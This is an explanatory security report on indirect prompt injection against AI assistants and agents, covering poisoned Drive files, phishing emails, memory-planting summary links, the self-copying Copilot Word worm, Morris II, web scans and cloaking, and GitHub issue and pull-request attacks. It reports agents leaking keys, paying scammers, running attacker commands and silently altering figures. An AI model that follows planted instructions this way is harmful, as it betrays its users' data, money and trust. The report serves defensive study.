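When an assistant can search a person's stored files, an attacker may not need an upload. The security researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated this in 2025 with a document that looked like an official company policy on meetings. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press account of the attack. The attacker first shares the document to the victim's Google Drive. In Bargury's video, the victim then asks ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting. ChatGPT follows a hidden instruction in the document to search the drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and add them to the web address of an image. Loading the image sends the keys to the attacker.

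The victim only asked an ordinary question. Bargury adds that the victim could also have uploaded the file personally, which would make the attack a conventional lure again. His demonstration used invented data and showed that the whole chain could work once. It doesn't show how often ChatGPT would pick the planted document out of a full drive, and an attacker who can't predict the victim's questions would depend on that.

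Email assistants can also remove the need for an upload, but one recent campaign still relied on a person opening an attachment. In October 2026, the email-security company Barracuda described a message aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The message looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters based on a sender's reputation. It had a password-protected attachment and included the password. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malicious software. If the recipient overlooked the message, hidden text could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox.

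In the other cases the lure is a way to deliver the injection, but here the injection makes the lure more convincing. People may well trust their own assistant's warning that an email is urgent more than they trust the email. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, so an employee who carried it out would be preparing to pay the attacker.

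Barracuda classed these as real examples, but it didn't say how widespread the October campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no victim. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported the technique of putting malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails in July of the year before.

Microsoft counted milder attempts in February 2026. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already typed. Microsoft's researchers found that some of these requests also told the assistant to remember the site's owner as a trusted source, so that it would favour the company in later conversations. Over 60 days, they found 50 distinct prompts of this type from 31 companies in AI-related links in email traffic. The companies were all real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and the researchers traced the practice to free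 tools marketed as a way to get noticed by AI.

As with pasted text, the attacker's words reach the assistant with the user's authority. One of the prompts combined the button with a download. It asked the assistant to summarise a PDF on a security company's site and to remember that company as an authority on security. The visitor gets a useful summary and has no reason to suspect that anything else happened.

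Microsoft counted prompts but did not measure clicks or changed recommendations. Its researchers show how a planted memory would appear in an assistant's settings, but they say the attempts varied in effectiveness. They could no longer reproduce some behaviour previously reported in Microsoft's own Copilot. Their accounts of ruined investors and misled parents are hypothetical.

There is little evidence of harm to users. The only deliveries known to have succeeded in large numbers are ICML's, where the organisers wrote the payload and the 398 authors harmed were penalised for breaking a rule. Neither Barracuda's emails nor Microsoft's buttons have a confirmed victim. The lack of confirmed victims is weak reassurance, though, because people would seldom find out that their assistant had slanted a summary or a recommendation.

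### Rules, warnings and training

ICML also provides the best evidence on whether a rule can stop people from uploading files. Its ban had about as much support as any organisation could give. Reviewers had agreed to it, the reviewing system displayed a reminder on every paper, and reviewers could lose their own submissions for breaking it. The trap was also publicly known for almost the entire review period. More than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers under the ban used a model anyway.

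The ban still changed behaviour, though it seems to have left many reviewers unaffected. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who would accept either, then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35.4% under the permissive policy. Such detectors make mistakes, but because the policies were randomly assigned, those mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Among reviewers who had avoided models, 61.7% gave the policy as a reason.

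Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Office workers face the same pressures. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy. A recruiter with 400 applications to read by Friday is unlikely to follow a rule against uploading CVs. Such a rule might only move the uploads to personal accounts, where the company can neither clean the files nor see what happened.

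A more practical rule is to allow uploads only through one approved tool, which can strip or flag hidden content before the model reads the file. Several ICML respondents proposed a similar rule for reviewing, in which the conference would run the model and log its use. Kim and colleagues think the idea is worth trying but point out that people may still use other tools. The approved tool would have to be at least as convenient as the chatbot they already have open.

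Warnings make more sense for links than for files. Microsoft advises people to hover over a summary button before clicking, to treat links to AI assistants as cautiously as programs they download, and to check their assistant's saved memories for entries they didn't create. Hovering helps because the prompt is part of the web address, so users can read it before they click. They can't check a PDF for hidden text this way.

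ICML's results give little direct evidence of whether people inspect files before uploading them. Of the model users Kim and colleagues asked, 83.7% said they checked the output "very" or "extremely" carefully, but checking the output is different from checking the file it came from. Most of the people known to have found hidden text this year did so because they worked in an unusual way. Spader, for example, was reading on paper, and Auer had converted his PDFs. Asking the assistant to look for hidden instructions worked poorly in Rao and colleagues' test, although the models they used date from 2024 and early 2025. The two newer assistants that Howard tried detected the extra quiz question without being asked to look for it.

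Training people to spot hidden text is therefore unpromising, and it would probably be more useful to teach them to consider who sent the file and what the sender stands to gain. A summary of an opponent's brief or a candidate's CV deserves more suspicion than a summary of one's own minutes, even when both files look clean. People can also learn to recognise when a summary turns into a request for action. Barracuda recommends that a person approve every payment and every change to a supplier's details, which could stop the invoice attack even after the lure and the payload had worked. The approver has to check the change with the supplier rather than rely on the assistant's summary, which the attacker has altered.

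## Poisoned document templates and reused documents

A lure has to work on each victim separately. An attacker who gets a payload into a template needs to succeed only once, because everyone who starts a document from that template copies the payload along with the headings and standard clauses. (Prompt templates and chat templates, which format text for a model, are different and belong with software add-ons.)

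People have little reason to suspect a template from their employer, a professional body or a website they have used for years. Saving a Word template under a new name always copies any hidden text, without needing an AI. The finished document then looks like the work of whoever filled it in. If a job applicant uses a CV layout that contains a payload, a recruiter who finds it will probably blame the applicant, as Auer at first blamed the authors at NeurIPS.

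A one-line payload in a template could reach the models of both the document's author and its recipient. With a contract form, for example, the author may ask an assistant to fill in the template, and the recipient may ask another assistant to summarise the result.

The attacker pays for this reach in other ways. Getting into a trusted template is hard, and the attacker can't know what people will write with it, so the payload has to suit many tasks. Wide copying also makes discovery more likely. Suppose that each person who uses the template has a 1% chance of noticing the hidden text, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of 200 users notices is then

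$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

The person who notices still has to work out that the text came from the template and tell someone who can fix it.

### Template injection before language models

Security specialists already use "template injection" for an attack that doesn't involve language models. *Template Injection* (2018) is entry T1221 in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. A Word document is an archive of smaller files, one of which can contain the web address of a template that Word fetches when someone opens the document. An attacker changes the address so that Word fetches a template containing malicious code, often a macro, a small program that runs inside Office. The document contains no malicious code when it arrives, so a scanner that inspects only the file may find nothing wrong. In another version, the address makes the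 victim's computer try to log in to the attacker's server, which can expose the victim's credentials.

MITRE lists a dozen hacking groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have used the technique. One of them, the Gamaredon Group, has also altered documents already on computers it had broken into. Of these cases, this is the closest to a poisoned template, because the next person to open such a document has good reason to trust it.

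A prompt injection in a template is only text, so it needs neither a remote server nor code. MITRE's countermeasures include disabling macros, running antivirus software and watching for Word connecting to remote templates. None of these would catch a paragraph of hidden English, because Word treats it like any other text. However, a prompt injection does nothing until a model reads it, while the older attack runs as soon as someone opens the document.

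### A worm in Word documents

On July 28, 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published *Context Collapse, Part 3*, which describes an attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's assistant for drafting and editing documents. The attack uses a prompt injection that spreads through ordinary office documents like a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one victim to the next.

The attack starts with a Word document that contains instructions in small white text. The victim uses this document as source material for a new draft. Copilot strips the text's colour and size before passing it to the model. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026), the payload had two parts. The first was an instruction to change the draft, and in the demonstration Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report. The second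 was an instruction to copy the payload into the draft and hide it there, supposedly to track sources and keep the page readable. Copilot did both without telling the user.

The draft now contains the payload. If a colleague uses it as source material for another report, Copilot changes that report too and copies the payload into it. This spread doesn't require the original document or any further action by the attacker. Måløy gives the hypothetical example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that has been compromised, then uses it in a financial report that circulates inside the company. The example shows how a file from outside can become an internal document with a colleague's name on it. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, points out that using the infected report as a template would set off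 the attack again.

In a mode called Work IQ, Copilot searches the user's OneDrive storage for relevant documents and can select the hostile file without the victim choosing it. The attacker then depends on the search picking that file, as in Bargury's demonstration.

In *AI Worming through Word*, Simon Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", called this the first example he had seen that deliberately copies its own instructions, though he had often seen white text before, including in job applications. Måløy's claim is a little narrower because researchers had already built a worm that spread by email. He calls this one among the first public demonstrations of a worm that spreads through documents in a mainstream office suite.

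### The earlier email worm

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues' mock email application forwarded an injection to the user's contacts. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) developed the idea into a worm called Morris II, which targets an email assistant that uses RAG to draw on stored messages. The assistant stores a poisoned message when it arrives. When a later search retrieves that message, its payload gets the model to copy the payload into the email it is writing and add private information from the victim's mail. The recipient's assistant stores the new email, and the cycle repeats.

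*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated study's tests, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The researchers also passed the payload along a chain of 20 hops. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied it and carried out the malicious part almost every time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell to 64%.

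These were controlled tests, and nobody has observed Morris II on public email systems. Cohen and colleagues predicted, in a passage quoted by MediaPost, that such worms would appear in real products within a few years. Måløy's attack partly supports that prediction, since it works in a commercial product but has appeared only in his own tests.

The document worm also spreads more slowly than the email worm. A reply drafted by an email assistant is already addressed to the next victim, while a Word draft can't spread the worm until its author shares it and someone else gives it to Copilot. But an infected report can sit in a shared folder for a year and still spread the worm when someone reuses it.

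### Microsoft's two fixes

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on March 6, 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on March 31. The first fix came on April 3 with a redesigned editing feature, which blocked his original wording. On April 9 he got the attack working again with a new payload, the one that changes financial figures. Microsoft's second fix, on July 14, was to upgrade the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6. OpenAI had announced on July 9, in *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), that Microsoft would make that model the preferred one in Word and the other Office applications.

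Måløy had planned to wait 90 days before publishing. He postponed once at Microsoft's request and then offered another two weeks, so he waited 144 days in total. The attack still worked when he published, but he argued that organisations can't reduce their exposure to a risk they don't know about. He withheld the exact wording of the payload.

Microsoft then said in a statement reproduced by TechRadar that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". This is mostly compatible with Måløy's account, although the two seem to conflict. jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) quotes Måløy as saying that each fix blocked the specific payloads he had submitted, so he needed altered ones afterwards. His original report had also described the general weakness, that instructions in a source document can influence a draft and copy themselves into it. Microsoft mentions safeguards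 against "this class of risk" but doesn't say that they eliminate it.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced anything more about the case since the summer. It may have changed Copilot without saying so, and it is unclear whether Måløy's last payload would work today.

Måløy doubts that a better model can solve the problem, because a model has to read a document to judge whether it is hostile, and by then the attacker's text is already influencing the judgement. Microsoft had conceded something similar in June. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* quotes the company as writing that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary." Måløy's argument is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from any model, but better models could still help, because a worm that fails more often spreads less.

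### How far a payload could spread

The demonstration covered two hops, from the hostile document to one draft and from that draft to another. It showed that copying can happen, but not how often it would happen in an office where people edit each other's work. Smith, in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, stresses that receiving, previewing or opening an infected file triggered nothing in the test, and that Måløy's report contains no evidence of attacks on real organisations.

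A simple calculation shows what the spread would depend on. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that people use each carrier as a source for $n$ new drafts written with an assistant, and that each of those drafts ends up with a working copy of the payload with probability $q$. The average number of new carriers that each carrier produces is

$$R = nq$$

This is the same quantity that epidemiologists use for infections. If $n$ is 6 and $q$ is 0.1, then $R$ is 0.6 and each generation of carriers is smaller than the last. The expected total, counting the original document, is

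$$1 + R + R^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-R} = \frac{1}{0.4} = 2.5$$

If $q$ rises to 0.3, then $R$ is 1.8 and the number of carriers grows on average, to about 19 in the fifth generation and about 357 in the tenth. If the drafts are independent, the payload still has about a 19% chance of dying out, mostly because the first few drafts may all fail to copy it.

With six reuses per carrier, the tipping point is a $q$ of one in six, so an imperfect defence can still stop the spread. If $R$ starts at 1.8, preventing a little under half of the copying would bring it below 1. But the first victim's report would still contain the wrong figures.

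Several of these assumptions fail in a real office. Most documents are never reused, and a few are reused constantly. If one document in a hundred becomes the source for 600 drafts and the other 99 for none, the average is still six. A payload in a random document would almost always spread no further, but one in the popular document could produce 180 carriers in a single step at a $q$ of 0.3. Templates therefore matter more than the average suggests, and an attacker would rather poison one template than a hundred ordinary reports.

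The probability of copying isn't constant either. A model has to reproduce the payload at each hop, and it may paraphrase or shorten it. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) followed a worm through chains of up to five AI agents and attributed most of its weakening to this drift in meaning. Saving a file under a new name doesn't change the payload, so it could survive many ordinary copies between two AI edits. The probability also depends on the attacker, who can write a new payload after each fix, as Måløy did twice, so an estimate of $q$ from last month's payload could be badly wrong.

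The calculation also doesn't account for people deleting old drafts, rewriting paragraphs and sometimes noticing that something is wrong. Måløy's payload would have been fairly conspicuous over a longer chain, because a figure that Copilot halved in three successive reports would end up at an eighth of its true value. A payload that altered one date or favoured one supplier would last longer. Colleagues also tend to reuse the same documents, so later copies of the worm would often land in drafts that already had one, and growth would slow as clean documents ran out.

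### Templates offered for download

An attacker could also publish a poisoned template and wait for people to download it. Office templates, legal forms and CV layouts are easy to find online, and researchers often start a paper from a style file for LaTeX, a typesetting system. A payload in any of these could reach the AI assistants of people who use the template and people who receive documents made from it.

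A downloadable template could plausibly carry a prompt injection, but this route is undocumented. Neither MITRE's entry on template injection nor the reports on Måløy's attack describe such a template. The survey of 36 incidents by Brodt and colleagues does include a category for AI worms. One of these is AgentHopper, a researcher's demonstration that spreads between coding assistants through code repositories rather than document templates.

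The closest thing to a real case is ICML's trap, which added invisible text to many authors' papers much as a malicious style file would. Unlike ICML, though, the publisher of a free template has to compete with many others for users.

Attackers' lack of motive might also explain the lack of cases. A payload that praised every candidate who used a CV template would mostly help strangers, and those who applied for the same job would cancel out each other's advantage. An attacker gains more from a payload that promotes a product or steals information from whoever reads the document, as with the summary buttons that Microsoft found. Such templates may also exist, but people blame the wrong person. Someone who finds hidden text in one CV has no obvious reason to look for the template it came from.

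### Protecting templates and checking drafts

An organisation can control its own templates much more closely than it can control incoming files. The obvious measure is a library that everyone can read but only a few people can change. Smith recommends storing approved source material separately from incoming files, and avoiding broad requests that let Copilot choose its own sources for important reports. New templates need the same separation, because offices often turn a good report into a template when people keep reusing it. If Copilot wrote that report from an infected source, the library would then distribute the payload with official approval. Somebody should inspect a document's full text, including any invisible text, before it enters the library.

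A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a template since its owner signed it, but not that the template was clean at the time. Signing a poisoned template would only make people trust it more. Filling in a signed template also invalidates the signature for the document as a whole, so signatures are useful for checking the master copy, but completed documents need a different check.

Comparison works better for templates because, unlike most files, they have a clean original to compare against. The text of a completed form should differ from the master only where someone filled it in, so an extra paragraph at the end stands out. The comparison has to use the extracted text rather than the visible pages. It becomes less useful when an assistant has rewritten much of the document, and a report drafted from scratch has no original. For those, Smith suggests comparing names, dates,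 totals and conclusions with the sources. A reader who only checks whether the prose sounds plausible would miss a halved figure.

Word's Document Inspector can detect text formatted with the "hidden" setting, but Smith cites Microsoft's guidance that it doesn't detect white text on a white background. A reviewer can reveal such text by setting all the text in a copy of the document to the automatic colour, though finding some doesn't prove an attack.

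Måløy similarly advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, review them before using them with Copilot, and check what Copilot produces before sharing it. The last check matters most for stopping the spread, because a document carrying the payload can't pass it to other people unless it is shared. But The Next Web observes that thorough review takes much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. An organisation could focus on documents that many people will reuse, where a missed payload would do the most damage, and accept lighter checks on memos that won't be reused.

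An ordinary program could catch the white text that Copilot itself added to Måløy's drafts by checking, before Word saves the file, whether the colour of new text makes it invisible. This check wouldn't stop Copilot from changing the figures or copying the payload, but the copy would be visible. An attacker might respond by disguising the payload as a normal paragraph, which is harder when every reader can see it.

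Once an infected document has circulated, the documents derived from it are hard to find. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) notes that legitimate users create and edit the infected documents, so their authorship doesn't look suspicious. Måløy proposes that generated documents include a record of their sources and the model's edits. This wouldn't prevent an injection, but it would let investigators trace an infected report back to its source and forward to everything written from it. Where no such record exists, Smith advises users to stop sharing the suspect file and every draft derived from it, write down who used which sources and when, and restore a version from before the infection. Deleting only the hidden line would leave the altered figures in place.

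## Web pages and public repositories that AI agents visit

An agent asked to compare insurance policies or repair a program chooses much of what it reads. An attacker who can guess which pages it will open can put a payload there in advance.

This is a watering hole attack, but the attacker has to predict which searches an agent's task will produce rather than know which sites people habitually visit. The site can be one that the user has never heard of. The user doesn't have to click anything, as they would with a summary button, and may never see the page. It can therefore be ugly, implausible or full of keywords, as long as the agent opens it.

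### How a page gets into an agent's context

An attacker can put an injection on their own site, which they fully control but which has no visitors, or in a comment, job advertisement or bug report on a site that already has visitors, where a moderator may delete it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The site's own operator had written 80.6% of the injections found, 17.6% were in material supplied by outsiders, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. The archive omits most social media, so the true share from users is probably higher.

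Next, the agent has to find the page. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) models an attacker who targets a main question and the follow-up searches an agent is likely to run. The agent sees each result's title, address and short summary, and sometimes the page's text. The study assumes that the search engine returns at least one of the attacker's pages for every one of these searches, though getting into the results may be the hardest step for an unknown site.

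Some agents will read an attacker's content as part of their assigned task, so the attacker doesn't have to lure them to it. A system that reviews advertisements has to open the page an advertiser submits, and an agent told to go through a project's bug reports will read all of them.

The payload then has to survive when the page is converted into model input. Khodayari and colleagues found about half of their 15,387 confirmed injections in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page and browsers don't display. An agent that receives only the page's text doesn't see these injections. Text hidden by the page's styling often survives extraction, as it does in uploaded files.

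To measure the effect of the format, the researchers took 100 of these payloads and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The models followed 3.9% of the payloads when they received plain text, 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, which includes the styling that hides a line, and 0.2% when they received the server's full raw response. The lower rates were partly due to errors, because the longer formats overflowed some models' contexts. Errors affected 20.3% of the HTML trials and 25.8% of the raw ones. The plain-text rate also depends on both whether a payload reached the model and whether the model followed it, since payloads in headers couldn't reach the model in that format.

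The smallest models did worst, following 8% of the payloads in plain text. Commercial models followed 0.6% across all formats and pointed out the injection in a quarter of trials. In six trials, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. The trials tested only summarization, so it is unclear how often an agent with tools would have acted on the same text.

Most of these payloads told the model to drop its task. Politer text that fits the task may work better. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI systems. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) found about 70 sites whose file said how to describe the site or which of its products to recommend. They asked six models questions that these directives could influence. The share of answers that followed a directive was about seven percentage points higher when it was left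 in than when it was removed, and warning the models that retrieved text was untrusted did not remove the effect. Many of these directives are just marketing, but a dishonest seller could use the same file.

### What scans of the web have found

In April 2026 Google published a scan for prompt injections in Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages each. The researchers first searched for phrases common in known injections. Most of the matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each passage fit the page's subject or looked out of place, and people checked the results.

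Many of the injections were pranks, such as hidden requests for the assistant to change its tone. Some site owners asked AI systems to add useful context to summaries, while others asked them to promote their business over its rivals. Other injections were meant to keep AI systems away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. The two groups Google classed as malicious were attempts to steal data, which were few, and attempts to make an assistant delete its user's files.

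Even among the malicious injections, Google found no significant number of advanced attacks, and many of the pages looked like experiments by individual site owners. Attackers had not yet adopted the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025, at least on the pages in the archive.

Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious detections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, but three months is a short period from which to project a trend. Google also gave no counts, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600, and it didn't say whether it had adjusted for the changing size of the archive.

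Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages across 285 sites, or roughly one page in 124,000 and one site in 87,000. They looked for 3,963 known phrases and reviewed every match. These counts are minimums, because the search would miss unfamiliar wording and most other languages. The rate was lowest among the 10,000 most popular sites and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000.

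An agent picking pages at random would therefore almost never encounter a known injection. But agents don't choose pages at random, so an attacker who targets one kind of search needs only a few pages that rank high in its results.

Defensive uses were also common. Across the archive and two other sources, Khodayari and colleagues counted 4,093 injections meant to protect personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 meant to expose AI visitors, for example by asking them to include a telltale word. They found 13 attempts to steal data. The largest group, with 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Many of these may also come from owners who resent AI crawlers, in which case they are prompt injections but not attacks on the user in the ordinary sense.

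### Planted text without known victims

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes twelve of the more dangerous cases. They include a betting site that presents itself as the official one, a page that tries to make an agent buy running shoes, and a spa that wants only favourable reviews. Across the company's wider data, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%).

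The most elaborate case was a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. It contained 24 separate injection attempts aimed at the AI systems that check advertisements for scams. Repetition makes sense because the attacker doesn't know how the checker reads a page and needs only one version to work. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it was the first real attempt of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed checker.

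Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published in the same week as Google's scan, describes ten more live pages, found by the security company Forcepoint. One page had instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another directed them to a donation link, and a third had instructions to delete what looked like a backup folder.

Sewani attributes most of these to attackers, which is doubtful for several. One page that asks for a secret key also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual word for the answer in a hacking competition. Another payload is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani takes for a disguise, though a joke is the simpler explanation.

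He also found the same wording on several sites and suggests that attackers share organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of their injections, but don't regard it as evidence of coordination. People often copy jokes and anti-AI notices from each other. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and concluded that neither team had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

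The reports can't be added together either, because some cases appear in more than one. The $5,000 request is in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists, and the running-shoe site appears again in a later report by the security company Zscaler.

All of these studies document planted text, but none has a record of a real agent reading it and following its instructions, which they would need to show a compromise. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which techniques succeed. A hidden instruction for visitors to delete their database therefore counts as "critical" even if every model that read it ignored it. The lack of documented victims may partly reflect poor records, since few users keep a copy of every page their agent opened.

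### Two scams that agents could find by searching

Zscaler's July 2026 report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two campaigns that come closer to organised crime. Their operators tried to get AI agents to find their pages as well as follow the instructions on them.

The first was a site posing as the documentation for a Python software library. Its operator filled the page with terms that a programmer, or a programmer's agent, would search for when an installation failed. Hidden text and the page's machine-readable description both presented buying a $3 licence as the routine way to fix an error. The operator had ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, each linked to a similar website. Some of the others offered tools for restaurant bookings, visas and market data.

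Because the library was fake, hardly any other pages compete for its name, so the site can easily reach the top of the search results. But nobody would search for the name without first seeing it somewhere. Agents and people could come across it in the repositories, although Zscaler doesn't report how many followed the links.

Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on the site in a sandbox with 26 models. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They make up 15% of the models tested, but this doesn't mean that a given agent has a 15% chance of paying. The test also didn't measure how often agents reach the site, and many agents have no payment tool.

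Zscaler describes its results as "measurable real-world impact", which overstates what a sandbox test can show. The only evidence of real payments was in the operator's cryptocurrency wallet, which had received larger sums than the site requested. Zscaler suspects that these came from earlier schemes. Human visitors also saw the demand for payment, so even a payment of the requested amount would not have shown that an agent sent it.

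The low price may be deliberate. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suggests that $1 to $5 is small enough to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits people set for their agents. Such limits reduce the loss from each payment but don't prevent this scam.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site used DeBank's name in its keywords and included hidden instructions for models to treat the site as the authoritative address. Zscaler gave the same 26 models the site's content and asked which addresses were trustworthy, varying the rest of the context.

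| What the models received | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the genuine DeBank site | None |
| The fake site and other web sources, without the genuine site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

A genuine page for comparison seems to help, but each of the other conditions produced only one error, so the difference could easily be chance. Oddly, GPT-5.4 rejected the fake site when it was the only source but accepted it when other sources were present. Repeated trials would show whether either error was typical.

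The question made the test easier because it asked the models to judge trustworthiness. An agent asked to check a user's balance would have to think of doing that without being told. In ordinary use, an attacker whose site outranks the genuine one may also keep the genuine site out of the context entirely, which would put the agent in one of the two conditions where a model failed.

### Issues and pull requests in public repositories

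Public code repositories have trusted web addresses but can contain text written by strangers. On GitHub, anyone can usually open an issue, which reports a problem, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. Maintainers increasingly ask agents to handle both, so an attacker can reach an agent by posting one, without having to get a page ranked in search results.

NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes a 2025 demonstration of this attack on a repository the company had made for the purpose. The researchers used an outside account to post an issue about a feature that didn't exist. The issue included a command that would supposedly reproduce the fault but actually gave the attacker control of the machine. They then asked a demonstration version of Anthropic's computer-use agent to help with the open issues. The agent read the issue on the screen and ran the command. Anthropic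 had released that version with a warning about prompt injection and advice to run it only in isolation.

The coding tool Cursor refused to run the command and warned the user that it would download and run remote code. The researchers then moved the harmful step out of the text and into a software package, and opened a pull request that added the package to the project. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, it installed the package to test the change, and the attacker again gained control.

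Cursor's guardrail stopped the attack in the issue because the text itself contained the dangerous instructions. The pull request needed only an ordinary-looking dependency, which the agent installed as part of its normal testing. A human reviewer who installed the package would also have been compromised. The agent increases the risk mainly because it installs dependencies automatically, on request, for every pull request in the queue.

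Cursor's operator instructions encouraged the agent to read issues and pull requests as useful sources of information about the code. In a public repository, this gives a stranger's bug report much the same standing as a maintainer's notes, though the advice is reasonable for a project whose contributors all know each other.

The demonstration worked only with Cursor set to run commands without approval. The researchers controlled both the repository and the attacking account, and they chose the user's requests. NVIDIA showed that each attack could work but did not measure how often it would. The requests were ordinary, though, and a maintainer could plausibly type either one.

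### Pages that only agents see

In the attacks described so far, a suspicious user could open the page and inspect the same code the agent received. A website can prevent this by cloaking, which means sending different content to different visitors. Spammers have long used cloaking to show one page to search engines and another to people.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025), written for the software company JFrog, proposes an attack in which a website sends its payload only to AI agents. The site can recognise many agents from the name they announce, their network address, traces of the software that drives their browser, or the way they move around a page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tries to tell agent systems apart by such traits, which could let an attacker write a payload for each.

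Zychlinski tested the idea on an internal site that showed people programming documentation but showed AI agents a page with instructions to identify themselves first, using a secret key stored on the user's computer. Cursor handed over the key with each of the three models he tried, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This was a small test on a site built to make the attack succeed, and the models date from 2025.

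Cloaking undermines manual review. *Security of Deep Research Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents that write long reports from many sources, points out that a person who checks a report's citations may find only clean pages. A moderator investigating a complaint and a security company's crawler have the same problem. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their scan would miss cloaked pages. In January 2026, they revisited pages that had injections in the HTML and found the injection gone from about a third. It was hard to tell whether the owner had removed it or the site was treating automated visitors differently.

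Chen and colleagues measured how common cloaking is. In October 2026 they visited 4,705 popular sites with two versions of the same software, one identifying itself as an ordinary browser and the other as ChatGPT's page fetcher. The ChatGPT version got the same page as the browser version on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%.

Most of the alterations were technical. The researchers found only four sites that served text addressed to AI systems and withheld it from browsers. Three offered documentation or an introduction to it. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave AI visitors a page with a bank's sponsored copy, which neither people nor Google's search crawler received. The advertisement was a hidden influence on what an assistant reads, but it was much less serious than stealing a key.

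Malicious cloaking may be more common than this suggests. The main survey covered popular sites, while an attacker's page is likely to be obscure. The researchers' requests also came from addresses that don't belong to OpenAI, so a site that checks addresses could have recognised them as fake and returned nothing unusual. The researchers also sent 326 requests through Anthropic's real fetcher, which received 77% of the pages that had been blocked for their imitation of it, so sites evidently do distinguish the real agent from a copy, at least when deciding whether to allow access.

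### Limiting and checking what an agent reads

The simplest defence is to restrict where an agent may go. A coding agent can often manage with a project's official documentation and the language's package index, and that limit would have kept it away from the $3 licence. The restriction is a bigger drawback in open-ended research, which depends on finding unfamiliar sources.

A list of approved sites is also too coarse when strangers can post on those sites. Nearly every developer would approve GitHub, and the agent could then read every issue on it. Filtering by author works better. An agent could treat text from maintainers as guidance and text from anyone else as a report to check, without permission to run commands or install packages mentioned in that report. The filter can't discard outsiders' reports, because somebody still has to read them.

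According to the survey of research agents, modern agents follow up and cross-check what they find, which often dilutes the influence of a single planted page. The survey also describes an attack that significantly raises success rates by adding one attacker-controlled result to every search the agent makes, so that the planted pages support each other. Ten websites under one operator, as in Zscaler's first campaign, could provide that kind of false agreement.

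Corroboration therefore depends on independent sources. For a company's address or a library's licence, an agent should look for a reference that the page's author doesn't control, such as an official registry or an address the user has saved. Corroboration protects only against false claims, so if a page persuades the agent to hand over a key, the harm occurs before a second source can contradict the page.

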